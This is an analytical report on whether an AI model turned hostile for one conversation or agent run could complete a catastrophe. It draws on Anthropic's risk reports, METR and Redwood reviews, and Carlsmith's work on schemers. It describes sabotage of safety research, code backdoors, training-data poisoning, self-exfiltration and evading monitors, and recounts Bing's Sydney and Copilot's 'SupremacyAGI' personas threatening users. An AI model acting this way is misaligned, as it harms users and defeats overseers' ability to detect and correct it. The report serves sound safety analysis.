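# Can an AI Complete a Catastrophic Action Within a Single Episode?

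## What it means to complete a catastrophe in one episode

A large language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce more text. Companies offer it as a chatbot, which answers a person, or as an agent, which also uses tools to read files, run commands and send messages, and can work for hours with little supervision. People who worry that such systems might cause a catastrophe usually imagine an AI that holds a harmful goal for months and hides it well. But a model could also do harm in one conversation or agent run and behave normally in all the others, and it is not obvious how much damage it could do that way.

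An AI agent might maintain software at a mid-sized company, with the same access as an engineer in that job. It can change code, release updates to customers, read company records and write to colleagues, and it has done this work thousands of times without trouble. On one run, something in its input, perhaps a strange document or a long quarrel with a user, makes it switch from its usual helpful persona (the character it enacts) to a hostile one. It spends the remaining six hours of the run using its access to do as much harm as it can. The next run starts from the usual instructions, so the helpful persona returns, and it has nothing to report if a manager asks about those six hours. The harm doesn't depend on whether the model feels malice, because any live commands it writes while playing a saboteur will still run.

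How often a model would turn hostile like this is a separate question from what it could achieve in six hours. An accident in which a careless agent wipes a disk is good evidence of what a run can do to a disk, but poor evidence of how often models turn on the people they work for.

### What carries over from one run to the next

A model's weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it responds to any input. They stay fixed in ordinary use. Everything else the model works with during a run (its instructions, the messages and files it has read, its own earlier output) sits in the context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. By default, the model loses that text when the run ends, and the next run starts with the same weights and a fresh context window.

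The tendency to turn hostile is stored in the weights, so it persists. The same strange document could set off the same shift next week. But during the second hostile run, the model would have no memory of the first and could not build on it.

Engineers have blurred this boundary for practical reasons. Long agent runs outgrow the context window, so engineers usually have the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary. A hostile persona might not survive this step, because a list of finished and unfinished tasks could bring back the normal assistant. But if the summary includes the hostile plan among the unfinished tasks, the model could carry on with it. Many agents can also start subagents, which are further copies of a model that work in parallel, each with its own context window. Some products have an optional memory feature that saves notes from one conversation and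 inserts them into later ones. A hostile run could write such a note, or it could leave a file where the next run will read it, a channel that mattered in a 2026 breach.

In this report, an episode is one continuous conversation or agent run, from the first input to the last output, including any subagents it starts. An agent that works for three days with forty subagents is still in a single episode, even if it writes summaries along the way. A new conversation that opens with saved notes is a new episode, although it doesn't start blank.

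### Two meanings of "episode"

The term "episode" comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model acts, receives a reward and adjusts. In *Scheming AIs*, a study of whether AIs might fake good behavior during training, Carlsmith (2023) distinguished two meanings of the term. One is the "intuitive episode", a natural-seeming unit that the trainers choose, with a reward at its end. It might be a game for a chess program or an exchange with one user for a chatbot.

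The "incentivized episode" is the span of time over which training punishes a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Its length depends on how training works, because training changes the model's weights based on what an action led to only up to some point in time. Carlsmith gives the example of training that starts on January 1 and finishes on July 1. The incentivized episode cannot exceed six months, since no weight change could have reflected anything later, and it may be much shorter.

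The episode that trainers define and the incentivized episode can differ in ways that are hard to see from outside. In one of Carlsmith's illustrations, an agent chooses each day between taking 1 point for itself and giving 10 points to the next day's agent, and the trainers call each day an episode. If training teaches the agent to give, the training pressure extends past the end of the day, and the incentivized episode is longer than a day. Krueger and colleagues ran this experiment with simple agents in 2020. Agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which strengthens whatever actions earned reward within the day, learned to take the point. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action, was less predictable. Of the five Q-learning agents whose results Carlsmith reproduces, three learned to take and two gave almost 90% of the time, although the algorithm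 ignored all reward after the day's end. Those two probably learned to give because an agent that usually gives tends to start its days with 10 points from the day before, and the running estimate credits those points to giving.

Carlsmith used the incentivized episode throughout the study and worried that readers would mix it up with the intuitive episode. One reader commented on Carlsmith's post that the concept was confused and that some conclusions about long-term goals were true only by definition. The reader conceded that the fix might be small, changing "this can't happen" to "this is rare."

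For the agent at the software company, the intuitive episode is the one that matters, because nobody is training the agent during those six hours. Its limits are practical: its context will vanish, its access may end, and no later run is likely to share its aim. These limits hold however the argument over the incentivized episode is settled. But that argument does show that a natural-looking boundary doesn't guarantee that a model's goals stop there. The imagined case assumes that a hostile run makes no plans for later runs, and a real model might violate that assumption.

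### The schemer and the one-run persona

Carlsmith drew the distinction to define a "schemer," an AI with goals that extend beyond the episode, which performs well in training so that it or other AIs can gain power later. Carlsmith estimated about a 25% chance that a model would be a schemer if it were goal-directed, somewhat above human level, aware of its own situation, and trained with standard methods. This estimate does not measure how often a persona shift would occur.

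A schemer can wait. It can behave well for a year, pass up a risky chance, or do a small part of a job and stop. It doesn't need memory to do this, because its goal is in the weights, so each new run has the same goal and can guess that earlier and later runs share it. A hostile persona that lasts for only one run can't count on other runs to share its goal. The next run will most likely enact the ordinary assistant, which may report or repair what it finds.

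A schemer also passes safety tests by recognizing them and behaving well, while a model prone to a rare persona shift passes honestly, because the tests never included whatever triggers the shift. Safety researchers call misbehavior that appears across many kinds of input pervasive misalignment. They call misbehavior confined to narrow circumstances, such as a persona shift, context-dependent misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the AI company's assessment of the dangers of its own models, discusses the two kinds separately.

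The contrast is less sharp than it first looks, partly because a persona that lasts six hours can still have an aim that lies years ahead, just as a dying man can write a will. But the persona will have no later chance to act on that aim, so whatever it wants done must either be finished by the end of the run or be able to continue without it.

The length of an episode also matters. Carlsmith points out that misaligned models that are not schemers become more like schemers as training episodes get longer. If episodes lasted a month, a model that cared only about its reward within the month would still have reason to help seize control of the reward process, provided this raised that reward before the month ended. Something similar holds in deployment. A hostile persona that had a month rather than ten minutes could hide, prepare and choose when to act instead of having to attack immediately,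 which would remove most of the advantage a schemer gets from being patient.

### How much harm is catastrophic

Legislators and companies have had to put numbers on the word. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, regulates the developers of the most advanced models. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from a database of AI legislation, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will "materially contribute" to either of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The model must also be doing something on a short list:

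- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acting in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Harm from information that is publicly available in much the same form elsewhere does not count.

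The wording of the definition affects whether a single hostile run could qualify. Serious injuries count toward the 50-person threshold, so a run could meet it without killing anyone. The billion dollars must come from damage to property or loss of it. Property can be intangible, but it is unclear whether a billion dollars in missed sales during an outage would count. A single incident is also different from a single episode, since fifty runs could contribute to one incident. The model must contribute materially to the incident but does not have to carry out all of it.

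New York moved toward the same threshold. Its RAISE Act originally used the term "critical harm," meaning death or serious injury to 100 or more people or at least $1 billion in damages. According to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the amended law uses the term "catastrophic risk" and lowers the threshold for deaths and serious injuries to more than 50 people. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

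OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company uses to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release, sets a much higher threshold than California's. It concerns the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That is at least 40 times California's figure for people and 200 times its figure for money, although "economic damage" is a broader category that would include the missed sales. OpenAI calls this "severe harm," but below, the term means something short of catastrophe. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that the company was replacing the framework. The framework was still in use on September 1, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* classed Astra under it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity.

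For legal purposes, OpenAI uses the lower threshold. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with California and European law, covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident, and states that the company's other framework may define catastrophe differently. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives no number. It uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning, with existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples.

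California's figures are a reasonable minimum for calling a harm catastrophic, and harms below them can be called severe or serious. OpenAI's threshold is much higher. A cyberattack that destroyed $2 billion of property would be a catastrophe under California's definition but would fall short of the Preparedness Framework's threshold by a factor of about a hundred.

Size is only part of what makes a harm catastrophic, because some large harms can be repaired. Here, a harm is irreversible if no response available after someone discovers the act can undo it. This depends on the circumstances as well as the act, so erasing a database is irreversible only if there is no backup. OpenAI has a related test for the dangers it tracks most closely, which requires that the harm be felt immediately or be inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. In describing sabotage by AI systems, Anthropic writes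 that irreversible "would generally mean unnoticed." That seems right for sabotage inside a software company, where engineers who spot a corrupted file can usually restore it. It does not hold for harm in general, since deaths from an explosion are irreversible even though everyone notices the explosion.

### Burning the letter, posting it, asking for it

"Complete" is ambiguous. In one sense, which this report calls "harm finished," an AI completes a catastrophe only if the deaths or losses themselves occur before the episode ends. Burning a letter to keep it from being read is complete in this sense, because once the letter has burned, the damage is done and nothing can reverse it.

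Now suppose the letter contains a false accusation and the writer wants it read. The writer drops it in a mailbox and leaves town. The writer has nothing left to do, because the postal service will deliver the letter. No harm has happened yet, and someone who finds out in time may be able to stop the letter. Similarly, an AI's catastrophe is "act finished" when the AI's last necessary action falls within the episode and the damage unfolds later without it.

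Or the writer asks a friend to compose the accusation, and the friend may agree, refuse or forget. This is "start only," meaning the episode begins something that other people, or other AI runs, must continue before severe harm can follow.

Posting a letter differs from asking a friend to do something because the mail carrier delivers whatever is in the bag, while the friend has to take up the project. Both involve another person, so the presence of other people can't be the distinction. Many other people and machines act as routinely as the carrier. Computers install updates from a trusted supplier, and clerks process forms that look correct. Some cases fall in between, such as an official who acts on a forged warning, partly following routine and partly exercising judgment. The more judgment the last step needs, the closer the case is to "start only".

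The agent at the software company could spend its six hours deleting records and their backups. That harm would be complete within the episode and may ruin the firm, but it would fall far short of a catastrophe. To cause a catastrophe in this sense, the agent would need access to something that can kill many people or destroy a billion dollars of property within hours. Only a few jobs provide such access, so whether an agent could complete a catastrophe in one episode depends almost entirely on what someone has connected it to.

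The agent could instead release an update with a hidden fault that takes effect a month later. The six-hour limit then restricts what the agent does, but not how long the damage continues. The amount of damage depends on how many machines accept the company's updates, how much relies on those machines, and whether anyone finds the fault within the month. An agent with the same access and the same six hours may therefore be dangerous in the second sense even if it is harmless in the first.

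In the start-only sense, an AI can begin a catastrophe in a single episode by sending a stranger a plan for an attack, as anyone could with one email. That sense is too weak to count as completing a catastrophe, because nearly all the difficulty lies in what the stranger does next. However, SB 53 requires only a material contribution, so one conversation that gave expert-level help with a biological weapon might meet its definition even if months of laboratory work remained.

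Which sense applies to a case can also depend on which outcome counts as the harm. Anthropic wants developers to rule out, among other dangers, sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe," for instance by tampering with how the next generation of models is trained. If the harm is the higher odds, a run that did this may have completed it by the time the run ends, but if the harm is the catastrophe itself, the run has only started it, since the later models would have to carry it out.

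## The argument that serious harm takes sustained effort, in Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models include an argument that a model that is only occasionally hostile could do little lasting damage, though Anthropic has never treated this argument as conclusive. In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) claimed strong reassurance against harms that require long, reliable, well-hidden work, but "less reassurance against pathways to harm that could result from one-off actions." It thought Opus 4 was unlikely to hold dangerous goals across interactions, but said the model might still do something clearly misaligned in a rare, isolated context.

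Two later documents contain fuller reasoning. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, covers a model called Claude Mythos Preview. The Risk Report of August 2026 covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly stronger internal model, which Anthropic calls Model 2. Neither has the argument as a list, but together they supply five premises:

1. Severe harm takes many steps.
2. A hostile persona that lasts for one run cannot spread its plan to other runs.
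3. The rare situations that make a model hostile seldom coincide with a good opportunity to do great damage.
4. A model that attacks once will probably attack again, and people will notice.
5. People can undo the damage they notice.

If severe harm takes more steps than one run can complete, and a run can't recruit other runs, then no single hostile run can cause severe harm. Even if one run could complete enough steps, it would still have to turn hostile while it had the right access. If it did cause damage, people would find out and repair it.

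Anthropic built this argument to address a model that works inside a powerful organization and uses its access there to make a later catastrophe more likely. The April update considers six ways this could happen at Anthropic. The model could do deliberately poor work on safety research in general, undermine a particular safety project, leave backdoors in code for later models to use, poison the data that will train those models, copy itself out of the company, or set up hidden copies within it. The August list adds sabotage at other AI developers and in major governments. The scope excludes honest mistakes, deliberate misuse by humans, and cyberattacks as a category of their own. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August document, Zvi Mowshowitz found the exclusion of cyberattacks odd. Neither list covers an agent that wrecks a bank's records, so the premises need a separate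 check before anyone applies them to such harms.

### Many steps in one run

The claim that severe harm takes many steps is most convincing when the harm comes from a model deliberately doing poor safety research. Each act is simple, such as introducing a bug in one experiment or drawing a false conclusion from another. But Anthropic's staff check important results, and a model would have to sabotage work very often to set the research back by much, so sabotage in a single run would do little damage.

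Other kinds of sabotage may need far fewer acts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of the actions needed to sabotage a safety project or poison training data. That complexity depends on the precautions a company takes. With no precautions, METR wrote, such sabotage might conceivably be within reach of 2025 models.

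Of the dangers Anthropic ranked in the pilot report, the one it could least rule out was that the model would leak proprietary information to hurt the company. This shows a weakness in the argument that serious harm takes sustained effort, because a leak can take a single message and can't be undone. Anthropic was somewhat reassured that this was also the danger furthest removed from direct catastrophe.

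Even where harm takes many steps, those steps may fit into one run. They mostly didn't in 2025, when Anthropic described Opus 4 as unreliable on complex tasks that required more than tens of minutes of autonomous work. By April 2026 it described Mythos Preview as highly capable, though not fully reliable, at a wide range of tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days. A plan that would have needed a dozen runs of Opus 4, each continuing from the last, might fit into one run of the later model. Even if severe harm still takes many steps, that could give much less protection than it did before.

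The evidence for an upper limit on what a model can do alone has also been thin. For Claude Opus 4.6, the model between these two, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom believed that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, from March 2026, pointed out that three of them had first said this was likely and two had said it was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up, and METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them. METR did not think a survey like this would reliably catch dangerous new abilities.

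### Recruiting other runs

If a job is too big for one run, a hostile persona needs help from other runs. In April, Anthropic considered a coding agent that turns hostile because of something it comes across, then tries to pass its new aims to other agents. It could leave text in shared code, send internal messages, or ask a user to post something online, but employees or automated systems read all of these channels. If a complicated plan, or the text that set off the hostility, reached hundreds of runs over a few days, somebody would probably see it. The first attempt to spread it might also fail and still alert people. Anthropic applied the same reasoning to a single long session in which the model has to continue from a summary.

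Anthropic concluded only that obstacles to spreading reduce the risk from attacks that take days and from attacks whose damage people can repair. These obstacles don't reduce the risk from a fast attack that needs no help.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, partly defends this analysis and partly warns that it may not hold for long. Redwood credited Anthropic as the only company that had discussed the spread of misalignment during deployment when assessing a particular model, and it largely agreed that the risk from Mythos Preview was small. But it argued that ambitious long-term goals tend to spread, since an AI with such a goal gains from getting other AIs to work on it. As an example of a trait spreading, it cited the period when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, often called itself "MechaHitler"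 on X as the behavior passed from one public reply to the next. Redwood thought something worse had been prevented mainly because Mythos Preview was not good enough at making long plans and carrying them out secretly, and it expected that limitation to disappear soon.

METR had raised a related concern in its first review of the Opus 4.6 report and dropped it after Anthropic revised the text. METR agreed that people would probably notice a hostile plan spreading inside Anthropic, but said the company had assumed that one could not spread outside the company and then reach the inside. In the April update, Anthropic addressed this possibility and rated the risk as low because few outsiders had access to Mythos Preview. That reason no longer applies once a company sells a model to the general public.

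### Hostile at the right moment

A one-run saboteur also needs luck, since it has only the access that its run happens to give it. This is the main reason Anthropic considers narrow misalignment less dangerous than the broad kind. In April it described a spectrum that runs from coherent misalignment to a model that misbehaves on one unique prompt, and only some of the time. In coherent misalignment, the assistant amounts to a single misaligned agent whose aims affect most of what it does, even if its behavior looks fine. Anthropic suggested a rough measure of where a model falls, which is the fraction of all possible inputs that trigger misaligned computation. The saboteur at the software company would be close to the narrow end.

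A broadly misaligned model will be misaligned when its best opportunity arrives. It can also take many small actions that add up, or take a minor action now that makes a larger one possible later. A narrow persona can do neither unless its trigger recurs or it can control what later runs read. Anthropic also expected such a persona to be cruder, because if it never appeared during training, training never penalized it and so never gave it a reason to hide.

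But the same narrowness can let such a persona get through testing unnoticed. To test this, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs into code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file. Anthropic's pre-release audit missed the problem, although its monitoring detected the harmful behavior. Audits had succeeded in all of Anthropic's earlier exercises of this kind. METR had said that some of those successes involved broad, common and easily triggered behavior, and gave it little evidence about whether Anthropic would catch anything rarer.

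The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that hostile contexts and good opportunities for harm seldom coincide. Anthropic expected this combination to be "rare, but possible." It also conceded that the two might be correlated, since a situation that looks like a good chance to do harm may also make a model more inclined to do it.

Mowshowitz based an objection on that concession, arguing that context-dependent misalignment is not much less dangerous than the pervasive kind and "might even be more dangerous." It could be triggered when the model is confident that nobody is testing it, or when it has enough leverage to gain a lot. Such a model would pass every test and turn hostile when it could do the most damage.

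Suppose, for illustration, that one run in a thousand has access to something that could cause severe harm. If hostility arises at random, only about one hostile run in a thousand will have that access, but if the access itself triggers the hostility, every hostile run will have it.

Mowshowitz's examples fit a model that recognizes an opportunity, which is more like Carlsmith's schemer than a persona brought on by a strange document. Redwood Research similarly suggested that misaligned AIs might try to spread their goals mainly when they have a good chance of success. But it added that an AI whose goals concern only its current task or run might take more risks, since it can't wait for a better moment. A one-run saboteur would take such risks and waste most of its attacks on poor targets. That supports Anthropic's premise, but only if what triggers the sabotage is unrelated to the model's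 access. An agent that runs a power company's systems during an emergency has both dangerous access and unusual, stressful input, so the trigger and the access could coincide without any strategy on the model's part.

### The sum in the August report

In August, Anthropic turned these distinctions into a formula. It defined an individual computation as misaligned if the computation could affect what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic trains its models on. It defined risk as the total catastrophic harm expected from such computations after people have done what they can to prevent it.

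Anthropic set aside two parts of this total, arguing that each was low. One was harm by routes other than its eight, and the other was misalignment that somebody had engineered on purpose. It divided the rest into known misalignment, which it has reason to believe exists, and two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which training or testing ought to reveal, and context-dependent misalignment, which they could plausibly miss. For each kind, the risk is a product:

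risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

Adding up the three products gives the total. Anthropic rated the factors in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown, context-dependent | Low (rated together with harm) | Low (rated together with probability) | Low |

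Anthropic rates the probability of known misalignment as "high" because it has observed its models sometimes taking reckless measures to complete a task. It rates the harm as low because it has seen no sign that the models pursue goals beyond the task.

The hostile persona belongs in the bottom row. Anthropic was less confident about this row than about its claim that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. Its argument relied on experience with earlier models and on the number of things a model would have to get right to cause a catastrophe through one of the eight routes. Mowshowitz called the arguments weak and mostly "our experience suggests this," but agreed that the conclusion was probably true for now. Mowshowitz also noted that the formula is true by definition and helps only if someone can measure its inputs.

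Multiplying the factors as if they were independent is also a problem, because Anthropic's reason for expecting people to limit the harm depends partly on the model attacking more than once. If hostility is rarer, the probability in the first column is lower, but people also have fewer attacks to notice, which weakens the case for a low figure in the last column.

### Whether a second attack would follow

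The August argument about noticing has four steps. A model that attacks will probably do so several times, monitoring will cover many of those attempts, it will probably detect at least one, and Anthropic will then probably be able to limit the harm. The mathematics behind the first step comes from the April update.

Suppose that a model gets *n* good opportunities to attack and attacks on each one with probability *p*, independently of what it does on the others. The number of attacks then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in *n* tosses of a biased coin. The chance of exactly one attack is

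*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

because the attack can fall on any of the *n* opportunities and the model has to hold back on all the rest. A model that wanted to attack exactly once would choose the *p* that makes this chance as large as possible. That value is *p* = 1/*n*, which gives one attack on average. The chance of exactly one attack then becomes

(1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1)

With three opportunities this is 44%. As *n* grows it falls toward 1/*e*, or about 37%. So even a model that had picked the ideal rate would more likely than not miss its aim. It would have about a 37% chance of never attacking and a 26% chance of attacking at least twice, which together make 63%. (In its footnote, Anthropic has the 63% right but the formula wrong. It gives (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n* − 1) as the chance of "never or at least twice," when it should be 1 minus that.)

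Anthropic added that no real model would achieve the ideal rate. When the company asked Mythos Preview to perform a harmless action at a specified low frequency, the model performed poorly, and it did worse than Opus 4.6 in one version of the test.

All this is good evidence that a model can't reliably arrange to attack exactly once. But Anthropic concluded that a model that attacked at least once would likely attack several times. The 63% doesn't support this stronger claim, because more than half of it consists of cases in which the model never attacks, which the claim excludes.

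The following test is this report's own calculation. Let *m* be the expected number of attacks over the whole deployment (*n* times *p*), and assume *n* is large. Given that at least one attack happens, the chance of exactly one is *m* / (*e*^*m* − 1).

| Expected attacks | No attack | Exactly one | Two or more | Exactly one, given at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 0.5% | 95% |
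| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 58% |
| 1.26 | 28% | 36% | 36% | 50% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 16% |

Anthropic used a rate of one expected attack. At that rate, if any attack occurs, there is a 58% chance that it is the only one and a 42% chance that there are more. At 0.1 expected attacks, the chance of there being only one is about 95%. Repeated attacks become more likely than a single attack only above about 1.26 expected attacks.

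How often a one-run persona acts depends on how often the triggering input appears, not on anyone's choice, so the finding that Mythos Preview is bad at acting at a set frequency doesn't apply. But even a tiny probability of an attack in each run can still produce many attacks over enough runs. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview was dishonest about reckless actions, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions (single stretches of output). At that rate, ten million completions would contain up to 20 such cases. In these cases the model cut corners on a task and then covered it up, which is far less serious than an attack, but they show how very rare behavior can recur across many runs.

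Uncertainty about the rate also supports Anthropic's argument. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the expected number of attacks is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 10. Then, given that one attack has happened, the chance of at least one more is about 56%, because the first attack makes the higher rate more probable. Attacks may also come in batches. If a document turns a model hostile and appears in fifty runs, fifty attacks could follow within a day. So for some triggers, repeated attacks may well be more likely than a single one. Whether they are depends on facts about the model and its use that the binomial formula doesn't include.

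Even a single attack might be noticed. Anthropic's best guess in April was that its monitoring would flag most kinds of attack by a coding agent from the record of a single run. To the extent that this is right, the argument doesn't depend on a second attack. Mowshowitz also doubted that dangerous misbehavior would stand out from the good deal of misbehavior that developers already see and tolerate. That doubt applies however many attacks there are.

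### Harm that people can undo

Even perfect detection would come only after a model had acted. If Anthropic's staff found that a model had sabotaged something, they would expect to reverse what it did, search for similar cases, block a repeat, and eventually change how they train models. These steps help if the damage is a corrupted experiment or a backdoor that nobody has used yet, but not if the first attack has already caused irreversible harm.

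Anthropic therefore limited the argument to threats it can recover from. For unrecoverable actions, it called after-the-fact monitoring "an unsuitable mitigation" and turned to measures that stop an action before it takes effect. The strength of these measures varies from one route to another. Anthropic also made an exception to the binomial argument for attacks in which the model changes its own weights or instructions in a way that discourages further attacks, because the argument relies on later attacks to expose the model, and none would follow.

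The August report still limits the claim about repeated attempts to reversible harms from use inside Anthropic, and excludes deliberately poor work. In a separate claim, Anthropic argued that the most likely routes to irreversible harm were a model copying itself out of the company or running hidden copies inside it, and that people would probably step in before either led to catastrophe. Mowshowitz rejected this argument for a model that copies itself out, seeing no reason to presume that an escaped Model 2 would be anything other than "quite bad."

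The limit matters more outside Anthropic than inside it, because people can mostly reverse sabotage of research once they find it. If an agent that can open valves at a chemical plant kills people within the run, neither noticing nor repair can help them. We can only hope that such a run is rare, that the agent lacks the access, or that something blocks it in time. When the agent finishes the act within the run but the harm comes later, as with the software agent's delayed update, noticing can still prevent the damage.

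### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has gradually raised its risk ratings. It called the risk from Opus 4 "very low, but not completely negligible" in 2025. In February 2026, it used nearly the same words for Opus 4.6, in a report whose threat model explicitly included AIs that pursue dangerous goals only occasionally. The April rating for Mythos Preview was "very low, but higher than for previous models," and in August the rating became "low."

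METR agreed with the ratings it reviewed but thought that several of the supporting claims about Opus 4.6 were weak without more analysis and experiments. The reviewers thought that the model might recognize when it was being tested, and examples of misbehavior that Anthropic's assessment had missed made them suspect that there were others. They also said that they would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Those weeks are reasonable evidence against frequent hostility, but they provide little evidence about something that might happen once a year. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* was harsher about a separate part of the February report, on the automation of research, and found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion.

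Anthropic raised the rating in August because it had become less sure of its arguments, not because the formula had changed. According to Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. In one of them, as Anthropic later described it, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to publish a malicious software package. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company as adding that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'."

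Mowshowitz thought that even this was too generous. Anthropic had rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low," and the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. He was inclined to say "medium," though he admitted that nobody has strictly defined these words. Anthropic had said in the pilot report that it offered no figure because it did not believe anyone understood the routes to catastrophe well enough for its staff to agree on a probability.

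## Bing's Sydney: a hostile persona with no means to act

In February 2023, Microsoft gave a limited group of testers access to a chatbot in its search engine, Bing, that used a model from OpenAI. Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the New York Times, talked to it for two hours on the evening of Valentine's Day. The Irish Times also published his column about the conversation, under the title *I’m deeply frightened by Bing’s artificial intelligence after testing it. Here’s why* (2023).

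At first, the chatbot introduced itself as Bing and politely declined to reveal its code name or instructions. Roose then brought up the "shadow self," Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and kept asking what Bing's would be like. The chatbot wrote that it was tired of its rules, wanted to be free, and would like to hack computers and spread propaganda. When Roose asked what it would do with no limits at all, it described engineering a deadly virus and persuading an engineer to hand over nuclear access codes. A safety filter then replaced that message with an error notice.

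After about an hour, the chatbot said that its real name was Sydney and that it was in love with Roose. For much of the second hour it insisted that his marriage was unhappy, even though he kept changing the subject. Roose finally asked for help buying a lawn rake, to see whether the chatbot would go back to being a helpful search assistant. It gave sensible advice and a list of links, but soon began declaring its love again.

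The chatbot was more threatening to other testers. According to TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That's No Laughing Matter*, it told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can blackmail you, I can threaten you, I can hack you," then deleted its messages. It also claimed to a journalist, without evidence, that it had spied on Microsoft employees through their webcams. Marvin von Hagen, a student in Germany, got the chatbot to reveal the name Sydney and an apparent list of its rules, and posted them on Twitter. Five days later, he asked the chatbot what it knew about him. The chatbot, which could search the web, called him a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality."

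### What Sydney could do

Sydney could read web pages and send text to the person in the conversation, but it couldn't hack Lazar or anyone else. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* mentions sending email and booking flights only as features that users had asked for. Von Hagen told TIME he didn't feel at risk of revenge, because the tool's capabilities were so limited.

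Any harm from Sydney therefore had to pass through a reader, which makes it "start only" in the terms used here. Such harm can still be serious. In February 2024, *Chatbots keep going rogue, as Microsoft probes AI-powered Copilot* (Davalos and Bass, 2024) described how Microsoft's later chatbot, Copilot, answered Colin Fraser, a data scientist who asked whether to "end it all." It first offered encouragement, but then suggested that perhaps he had nothing to live for, and closed with a devil emoji. Microsoft blamed prompts that people had crafted to get around its safety systems, but Fraser denied having done anything sneaky. If someone in despair had acted on such a reply, the harm would have been severe and irreversible, though far below any threshold for a catastrophe.

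The same month, Copilot users found that a single message could bring out a hostile character. The message complained about the chatbot's supposed new name, SupremacyAGI, and a supposed legal duty to worship it. Copilot often played along. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* quotes replies in which it ordered users to kneel and threatened them with torture and death. *Microsoft Copilot has alternate ‘god-like’ persona* reported that Microsoft called this "an exploit, not a feature." Microsoft patched it within days.

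Sydney was easy to stop. Roose could have cleared the conversation at any time. Microsoft found that the problems tended to occur in sessions of 15 or more questions. It said that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes picked up the user's tone. In *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the company announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day, with the context cleared after each session. Few people would lose very long sessions, since only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A company could hardly set such a limit on an agent, which may need hundreds of steps to finish an ordinary job.

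These reports don't show how often Sydney appeared, because they come from people who went looking for strange behavior or thought it worth publishing. Roose admitted to pushing the chatbot out of its comfort zone. Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce the stories by reusing other people's prompts, but this never seemed to work. He finally succeeded by following up on von Hagen's post.

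### Why a model has other characters to play

Roose wondered whether the model was drawing on science fiction in which an AI seduces a human. Three years later, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out a general version of this idea in *The Persona Selection Model*, crediting it to many earlier writers. In pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict how all kinds of text continue. To predict what a character in a novel or a person on a web forum will write next, it has to learn what such people want and how they talk, so it becomes able to simulate many characters. Post-training then favors and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant, but the right context can still bring out the others.

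On this account, a resentful machine is a likely character in a two-hour conversation about dark desires, and a message about worshipping SupremacyAGI is the opening of a story about a tyrant. The account fits both cases well, but nobody has published measurements of the Bing model's internals that would confirm it.

Training experiments provide better evidence. In early 2025, a group led by Owain Evans trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user, and in conversations unrelated to code, the model began to express a wish to harm people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues argue that a character who slips vulnerabilities into someone's code is probably malicious, so training on the code strengthens a malicious character in other contexts too. This also explains why the same training doesn't make the model broadly hostile if the user asks for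 insecure code, since a helpful assistant would write it on request. OpenAI's researchers found a pattern inside GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment, and the same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters.

These experiments suggest that the model already contains a hostile character, complete with opinions and habits, and that a fairly small intervention can select it. But the experiments changed the model's weights, so the hostility they produced could appear in any run. They don't show that a strange document could make a model hostile for six hours.

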